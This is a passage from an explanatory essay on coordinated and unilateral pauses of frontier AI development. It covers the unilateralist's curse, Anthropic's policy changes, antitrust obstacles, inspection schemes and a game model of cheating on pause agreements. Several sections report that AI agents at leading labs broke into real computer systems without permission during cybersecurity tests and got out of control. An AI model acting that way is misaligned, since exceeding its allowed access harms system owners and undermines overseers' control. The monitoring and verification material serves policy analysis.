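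Finally, people can keep their own opinions but follow a rule about who decides, or "comply in action, defy in thought". They might defer to a law or custom, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think that a vote would go their way. Even a silly rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide. For five people and an act worth −1, the model gives these results:

| How the group decides | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead |
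|---|---|
| Each person acts on their own estimate | 58% |
| One person decides for everyone | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% |

These figures depend on developers making independent errors, but AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they share many mistakes, five developers behave more like two or three independent ones. That weakens the curse but also makes a vote less useful, since most developers may make the same mistake.

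It also matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out an act only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed them. Leaving these people out skews the result. A vote among frontier developers would have this fault, because it would exclude everyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build. It would also exclude nearly everyone the decision affects.

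National law doesn't fully solve the problem either. If companies defer to their own governments, the governments make the choice instead, and the one that views the act most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

### Would sensible people correct for it anyway?

The curse depends on people acting on their first impressions. Someone who thinks harder will notice that their choice matters only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others have probably all judged the act harmful, which is a good reason to question one's own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse this way without talking to each other, though they doubt that real people can usually do the calculation.

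Even perfect reasoning doesn't remove the problem completely. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, the stakes are the same either way, and each of five people forms an impression that is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression acts, a bad act goes ahead 76% of the time. They can't all decide to hold back, because then nobody could learn anything from the others' inaction, and each would again have reason to act on a favourable impression. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, a person with a favourable impression acts 43% of the time. A bad act still goes ahead 43% of the time, and the group misses a good one 14% of the time.

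With fifteen people, the chance that a bad act goes ahead rises to 99% if they act on first impressions, but stays at about 43% if they reason this way. So rational people avoid the part of the curse that grows with group size, but they would do much better by voting. A majority vote among the original five would let a bad act through only 10% of the time.

A developer deciding whether to continue during a declared pause has an easier task, because it can see that its rivals have stopped. It might discount their judgement if it thinks they stopped for another reason, such as a shortage of chips. But if it never asks what they may have noticed, it can't claim that it had no way of knowing.

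### Three sorts of carelessness

Acting alone might go with carelessness for three different reasons. One is underrating the risk, which is the error the curse produces. A developer that continues through a pause may sincerely believe that its models are safe, and new evidence could change its mind. It could also be right. If the pause is a mistake, the curse gives no reason to expect that the developer that continues is wrong.

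A developer might also act alone because it cares less about the risk. It might agree with its rivals that a training run has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and still go ahead for the money or the power. More evidence about the danger won't stop such a developer, but fines and inspections might. Bostrom and colleagues leave such actors out of their model.

Acting alone can also make a fairly careful person less careful, because they skip the checks that come from consulting others. A colleague can often spot a mistake that the person who made it can't. A developer that trains a model in secret has to do without outside evaluators, however much it cares about safety, just as He Jiankui had little independent scrutiny when he secretly created gene-edited babies.

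All of this also applies to people who campaign for a pause. A group might plan a disruptive protest, or an open letter with unchecked signatures, that will make the whole movement look foolish. It may have misjudged how the public will react, it may care more about attracting members than about its allies' reputation, or it may never have shown the plan to anyone who would have found the problem.

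The curse is worse for campaigners than for developers because there are more campaigners. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, but almost any supporter of a pause can do something embarrassing in its name. In the model of the curse, a person misjudges an act worth −2 as worth doing only about 2% of the time, but if a hundred people could do it, at least one of them does 90% of the time.

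### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history poses a problem for their principle. Many advances that people now admire came from dissidents who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the papers and followed the result, he would presumably not have leaked them.

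"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that people who acted alone have often done good. People may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. A wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. And if other pressures once made people too deferential, the curse could have done some good by counteracting them, but science now rewards originality, so those pressures may no longer offset the curse.

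*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects that last point. Loyalty to friends, the urge to conform, and punishments ranging from prison to missed promotions still restrain people. Its other examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of an American missile attack in 1983 as a false alarm. On this view, anyone who wants to stop an act should explain the harm it would do rather than rely on a general rule against acting alone. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform about as much as the curse requires, without realising it. If so, consciously following a principle of conformity as well would make them conform too much.

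Conformity can also make a group's beliefs less accurate. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) uses a model of scientific communities to challenge the view that copying others generally improves people's beliefs. This is a good objection to adopting the majority's opinion, but a much weaker objection to letting the majority decide while still arguing with it.

These objections are stronger for some people than for others. An employee who exposes a danger inside an AI company faces the same pressures that made life hard for Ellsberg, but a company that trains a larger model during a pause faces few of them, and its investors and customers may well reward it. Tubman and Schindler defied governments whose aims they rejected, whereas the unilateralist's curse is about people who share a goal and disagree over how to reach it. Petrov is remembered for what he declined to do, so he is a better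 precedent for pausing unilaterally than for breaking a joint pause.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts that the curse is real but thinks society often copes with it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who try things that most people expect to fail. Armstrong worries about the curse mainly in three areas where such protections are missing: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He puts future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three.

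Ten years later, his exception matters more for AI than his general rule. Frontier AI now gets some outside testing, but nothing like the series of trials a new drug must pass before it reaches patients. Later drug trials help only because a bad drug does limited harm before the trials reveal the problem. If a training run could itself cause a disaster, a check before release might come too late.

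### When only the careful stop

So far, acting alone has meant going ahead. A developer can also act alone by pausing, and in that case it may be the more careful one. If only careful developers pause, less careful ones may take the lead.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that effectively slowing AI development would probably be good, but warns that a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front.

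*We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) applies similar reasoning to government policy. Karnofsky, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He was much less sure about what he called a partial pause. One country might stop while researchers moved to another. A ban might cover large training runs but not better chips or algorithms, and progress would then come all at once when the ban ended. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that they worked as an honour system, where the people most worried about AI stopped building it and the least worried carried on.

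He thought a partial pause under an American law banning training runs beyond the current frontier would probably help, even without international enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. But he thought an executive order would do harm if it was patchily enforced and the next president might cancel it. He had very low confidence in the first judgement and called the second a guess.

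Some opponents of pausing expect severe displacement. They predict that the researchers who care least about safety would move to countries without a pause, or work for them remotely. They also expect governments outside the pause to invest more to take advantage of it, and illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad. Less careful people would then do a larger share of the remaining work, but with fewer colleagues and, if the pausing countries controlled the supply of chips, less computing power. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect the work to become less careful than to expect it to go as fast.

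Whether a unilateral pause raises the overall risk of disaster depends on how much safer it makes the developer that pauses, how much it lowers that developer's chance of being first, and how dangerous its rival is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careful developer has a 70% chance of being first to build very powerful AI. The chance of a disaster is 10% if it is first and 30% if its rival is. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%. If the careful developer pauses for long enough to halve its own risk, and its chance of being first falls to 40%, the overall chance rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, or 20%.

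If the rival's risk is only 15%, the same pause lowers the overall risk slightly, from 11.5% to 11%. The pause breaks even when the rival is about 1.7 times as dangerous as the careful developer was before it paused, and raises the overall risk if the rival is more dangerous than that. A pause therefore backfires only if the developer is much more careful than its rivals, or if it loses a lot of ground by pausing and gains little safety.

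The main excuse for not pausing alone is that the world is safer if the most careful developer stays ahead. Any developer can make this argument about itself, which is a serious weakness. Several companies may each believe it, but at most one of them can be the most careful. Each has to estimate how its care compares with that of rivals whose work it can't see, and the unilateralist's curse applies because those that most overrate themselves are the most likely to keep going.

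### Are the followers less careful?

Anthropic's essay does not identify the least cautious developers. The most direct evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index*, for which the Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade AI companies. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed.

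This fits the claim that the followers are less careful, but it isn't strong evidence for it. The grades are more than a year old, and they come from an organisation that campaigns against racing to build more powerful AI. They also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that takes precautions without writing about them will score badly. No company did well, and none scored above a D on planning for the control of AI more capable than people, which weakens the argument for keeping the leader in front.

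The events of 2026 make this question harder to answer, because the agents that got out of control belonged to the two leading developers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence in the tests concerned, and that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks. The company later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was.

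The leading developers are not necessarily less careful than the others. More capable models can cause trouble in more ways, and a company that searches its records for incidents will find more of them than a company that doesn't. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Without comparable inspections at Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, nobody can say how many similar incidents they have had.

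A follower's present habits may also be a poor guide to what it would do in the lead. OpenAI tightened its controls considerably in the summer of 2026, after an incident and a warning that its next model might be extremely dangerous in the hands of hackers. A follower might do the same once it reached that point, or it might be too eager to stay in front. A company head who wants to justify racing by pointing to a rival's carelessness needs evidence of how that rival would behave in the lead, and there is very little.

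### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause alone under certain conditions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

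Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause and now promised to introduce safeguards and publish information about risks. The policy provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

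The case for the change is largely that if careless rivals won't stop, a company that does may lose its influence over how AI develops and make nobody safer. There was also a practical reason, which is that the old policy would probably soon have required protection against thieves backed by a foreign state, and Anthropic might have had to stop for years to achieve it.

On the other hand, a promise to stop is most valuable when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic removed this one as that point seemed to be approaching. Earlier versions of its policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments, especially if competitors made no similar ones, so the promise was never as firm as many people thought. But the promise itself did not depend on what rivals did. By June, the company said it expected to pause if the others verifiably paused too. This position is reasonable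 in an assurance game, but it leaves the company free to continue as long as nobody arranges a verifiable joint pause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in the summer of 2026

Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some of their work anyway. In both cases, AI agents had broken into real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI acted first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

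On 31 August, Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to disclose its own pauses, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It had stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and the riskier tasks in their reinforcement learning.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Varied; many tasks involving its next model, Astra, were still on hold on 18 August |
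| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still on hold on 31 August |

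The date on which OpenAI restarted its largest run comes from its later post *Path to Astra*.

Neither company has given a dollar figure for these pauses. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring, which continues after the pause ends, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the summer, but it described an earlier effort. From April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them.

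That spring work is better evidence of care than the summer pauses, because Anthropic did it before the incidents came to light. The summer pauses show that both companies would accept delays once something had visibly gone wrong. Pausing because they expected danger would have shown more care. Still, both did pause, and Anthropic did so without a policy requiring it.

Axios noted that when Anthropic disclosed its pauses, it repeated its call for the wider industry to slow down. Both companies still led the field in the autumn, so they evidently didn't lose the lead by holding back some of their work for a few weeks in the summer. But this is weak evidence against the fear that careless rivals will overtake a developer that stops alone. The pauses were mostly short and covered only some of each company's work, and they overlapped, so neither leader had a clear chance to pull ahead while the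 other paused.

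## What would an agreement need in order to hold?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, but neither had to tell the other what it had stopped or wait for the other before restarting. A coordinated pause would need rules on disclosure and restarting. Those rules would hold only if developers could lawfully agree to them, check that the others were following them, and respond to cheating before the cheater gained an advantage.

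### A pause that begins with a failed test

The most fully worked-out design dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a pause that starts only if a test finds something dangerous. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
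2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models. It also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls.
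5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one it failed.

Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. If the danger threshold is too low, developers will be pausing all the time, and if it is too high, the scheme will miss dangerous models. Similarity could depend on a model's design, size, training data or computing power, so when a rival's model fails a test, a developer will have many ways to argue that its own model is different.

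The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a developer stop:

| Version | Who tests the models | What keeps developers to the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
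| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start because it is close to what developers already do. The summer of 2026 was roughly a trial of it. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Publicity therefore achieved part of what step 3 is meant to do, but nobody could make the other developers look. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions to this one. A developer that does its own testing can choose tests its models will pass, and a single developer that doesn't take part could be enough to cause severe harm.

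In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with each other, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Courts in many countries find it hard to make a company keep its promise rather than pay for breaking it. A developer could therefore choose to pay the penalty and continue its work. Penalties tied to revenue would help, but Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement at all.

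They thought a mutual auditor offered the best balance between usefulness and feasibility. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test everyone's models and tell the other developers when a model failed. But companies would have to trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. If they used several auditors instead, they would struggle to agree on a common threshold, and a developer that was behind might want a model to fail so that everyone ahead of it had to wait. A leading developer could also fake a failure to trigger a pause and hold back its competitors. This would probably involve several teams, though, so protecting whistleblowers would make it riskier.

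A legal requirement lets a regulator investigate and fine developers. Alaga and Schuett wanted one eventually, but they expected it to take time and feared that companies would lobby for weak rules or that regulators would not enforce them. A national law also doesn't bind developers in other countries. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought people worried too much about China catching up during an American pause, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That reason is weaker now, since Amodei puts Chinese models within about a year of American ones.

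### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to compete less. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, customers pay more and the bakers may profit. An agreement to delay better AI models looks similar to customers.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se and don't consider any justification for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

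Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition gives better results, and it refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Developers defending a pause would be making much the same argument. They could add that an AI disaster would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them, which Felstead thinks a court might view more sympathetically. But a company that tried this defence could spend years in court and have to pay three times the damage it had caused.

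The legal risk depends on the version of the scheme. Developers that pause separately under public pressure run little risk, because they have made no agreement. A contract among competitors carries the most risk. The mutual auditor falls in between. Each developer deals only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another's product. A legal requirement largely removes the problem, because the companies would be pausing to comply with the law rather than by agreement with each other.

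Firm commitments, notices, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they are also evidence of an agreement. Alaga and Schuett advise American developers not to retaliate against companies that stay out, yet the prospect of retaliation helps keep rivals cooperating in repeated games.

Recent antitrust cases raise some doubt about whether a mutual auditor would be legal. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had given private data to the same pricing software and largely followed its recommendations, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. An auditor that collects private test results from rivals and then tells them all to stop would work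 somewhat like that software, although those cases were about room prices.

Private lawsuits are already a practical problem. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the company heads made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to any company deciding on its own to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is "too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme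 Court told the engineers. Praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed contract to pause would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

### Exemptions, guidance and what officials have said

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested several remedies in March, and in June he added a law that would itself require developers to stop:

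| Remedy | What it would do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Bring safety pauses under the rule of reason and end triple damages for them | The companies could still lose; the Act now excludes agreements that limit output |
| Copy the 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Let developers share findings about dangerous models | Sharing a finding is not the same as agreeing to stop |
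| Issue new federal guidelines on collaboration | Say when the authorities would accept a pause | States and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review letter | Get its view of one specific plan | States and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Require a pause by law | Leave no private agreement to challenge | Congress seems unlikely to pass it soon |

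In December 2024, the US antitrust authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. By June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into such collaboration, and several respondents asked for antitrust protection for AI developers' safety work.

After Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September, officials mostly replied that developers didn't need one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because they could use both to shut out newcomers. He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate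 coordination on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that his department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

These replies are more useful for companies that want to discuss safety than for companies that want to pause. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement by the authorities that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq notes that this doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, likewise saw no need for a waiver to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A developer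 that signed an agreement to pause would still have little official reassurance that doing so was legal.

Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts, though it says they come from across the political spectrum. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another thought that the authorities should not weigh safety against competition at all, and that the engineers' case might forbid it.

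Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of carmakers that the EU fined for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. A pause would likewise be an agreement between rivals not to improve their products, although it would hold back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protected it. Article 101(3) can exempt agreements that promote technical or economic progress and share the benefits with consumers, provided they restrict competition no more than necessary and do not eliminate it from much of the market. A pause by every leading developer might fail that last condition.

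Most of these difficulties disappear if a government orders the pause, or if two governments agree on it and each imposes it at home. In the second case, each government then has to find out whether the other side has stopped.

### What inspectors could see

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, relies heavily on inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the plan. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power and open its research to scrutiny. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited centres.

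Physical equipment is the easiest thing to check, because frontier training needs so much of it. Software is harder:

| What the agreement covers | How outsiders could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Declarations and physical counts | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Data centres | Visits and audits | A hidden site |
| Training runs | Records of what each cluster of chips has done | A banned run that looks like permitted work |
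| The model in use | Comparing it with the model that auditors tested | Changes made afterwards |
| Models used only inside a company | Evaluators with access to the company's systems; whistleblowers | A project that few employees know about |
| Better algorithms | Interviews, documents and open research | Ideas that need little computing power to develop |

Auditors need to compare models because a developer could show them one and use another. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested before release differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggest that auditors compute a hash of the tested model's weights, which is a short code that changes if the weights change. The company supplying the computing power could then check that the model it was running had the same hash. Auditors could also give both versions the same secret questions and compare the answers. Neither method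 is much use for a model that its developer keeps updating, so auditors would need to test it again after each important change.

Developers would presumably keep serving customers during a pause, so inspectors would also have to tell whether a busy data centre was doing this permitted work or training. The inference-only chips that researchers proposed in October 2026 would make this much easier because they are unsuitable for frontier training.

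Algorithmic progress is probably the hardest to monitor. If a researcher finds a way to train an equally good model with half the chips, counting chips will not reveal it. Developers could also save up such improvements and combine them when the pause ends, causing the sudden jump in capability that worries some critics of pausing. Safety research can also increase capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was meant partly to make models safer but also made them more useful. Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power available for safety research during a pause, and cap how much capability it may add.

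Monitoring internal models requires people inside the company. A developer could let outsiders read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Amodei's plan goes further and would give outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. American companies might allow an American organisation this kind of access, but it is hard to imagine either the American or the Chinese government allowing it to the other.

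Inspections can also endanger the party that allows them. Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Someone who can read training records may learn how to train a better model. Alaga and Schuett add that auditors are unlikely to be as secure as a leading developer, so secrets might be easier to steal from them. Letting auditors examine a model's weights only in a room with no outside connection would reduce the danger.

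### Does undetected cheating make an agreement worthless?

No inspection system can prove that a country has no hidden data centre. Opponents can argue that this alone rules out a pause, because if secret progress could give one side a decisive advantage, an honest party would take an unacceptable risk by stopping.

Arms controllers faced a similar difficulty with nuclear weapons. Gan recounts that a 1989 American assessment of how to verify limits on strategic arms separated three tasks: gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. On this approach, a country can tolerate some undetected cheating as long as it would probably discover a serious violation early enough to respond. It needs a long enough response window, the time it has to act before a rival's gain becomes decisive.

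Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers on this with a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. He chose the following payoffs for illustration, and they are the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

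The payoffs come from the following assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and controlling the technology is worth another 4, which the two countries would split equally if both developed it or both paused. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops the technology and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing lowers it by 0.8. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

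A country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. It will restart, so the threat to do so is credible. Now let q be the chance that it discovers the cheating in time. The cheat gets 1.0 if it is caught and 3.2 if it isn't, and it has no reason to cheat as long as

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5.

This is true when q is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. An inspection system that would miss two out of three secret programmes could therefore still deter them.

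That is a good answer to the claim that an agreement needs perfect verification, but a government that cheats anyway, because it is reckless or has misjudged its chances, still succeeds 68% of the time. A 90% chance of catching it in time would take about six times as much monitoring, which the countries in Gan's example wouldn't pay for. Even if they spent everything they gained from the agreement on monitoring, their chance of catching a cheat in time would be only about 49% at the start of the pause.

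The answer also depends on how tempting cheating is. Gan values successful cheating at 3.2. If that value were above about 3.9 and nothing else changed, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would exceed the benefit of the agreement. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will control the future would put the value far higher. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In a real dispute, the accused country would deny the accusation, and its rival would have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to end the agreement.

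### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because most of its progress has come from diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. As it gets closer, there is less left to learn, and it has to rely on its own slower research.

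A simplified version shows how this works. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower catches up with a halted leader in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was G / (a + δG) months behind. If diffusion supplied 80% of its speed, δG was four times a, so the follower was 0.8/δ months behind. It would need (ln 5)/δ months to catch up, or about 1.6/δ, which is about twice as long. In Gan's full model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

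The response window is twelve months only at the beginning of the pause. Both countries have stopped improving their models, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts after two years can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. Catch-up time falls by roughly half rather than three-quarters, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

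A shorter window means that inspectors have less time to find the secret programme, so each country has to pay for more monitoring to keep the chance of catching it at 32%. The agreement is worth 1.5 to each country before this expense, the difference between 2.5 for pausing and 1.0 for racing:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Is the agreement still worth it? |
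|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The monitoring cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Their AI models haven't changed since the pause began, and the leader is still as far ahead as it was then, so comparing the models wouldn't show that the agreement was about to fail.

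Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
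| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, a window of 3.45 months is enough. Cooperation still holds at month 31.8, because only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain and a follower that started cheating would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The game doesn't cover those last months.

Agreed safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable to both sides, without helping a cheater catch up. A pause is much harder to sustain when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Even if the follower is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is too short a window unless monitoring is cheap. This makes a pause among the American companies look less likely to hold, because they have similar resources and are only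 months apart. However, a government could order a company that cheats to stop, which is an advantage companies have over countries. In Gan's game, the only response to cheating is to start racing again.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes his calibration as illustrative, and the dates are not estimates of how long a real agreement would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, and writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control.

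The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous racing is. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan simulates a scenario in which racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause carries a 2.3% chance. With those figures in the game, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race too, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is only slightly better than racing, so cooperation ends after a few days.

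In this game, a follower that cheats also wins by overtaking the leader's frozen model, even temporarily. If winning instead meant being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower's cheating would not be decisive in Gan's example. The leader would restart on schedule, overtake the follower again and get there first, in month 39.6. Whether a lead of a few months would be decisive depends on military and political power, so the answer has to be built into the model as an assumption.

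The shrinking window is more believable than any of the dates. It follows from freezing the models while computing power keeps growing, and it appears in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all. It also suggests that an agreement should limit new chips as well as new models. If the follower's computing power stopped growing, its catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. The October proposal for inference-only chips would have much the same effect. Plan A needs something like this, or much cheaper monitoring, more than most proposals do, because its pause is supposed to last five years.

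## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and how was it received?

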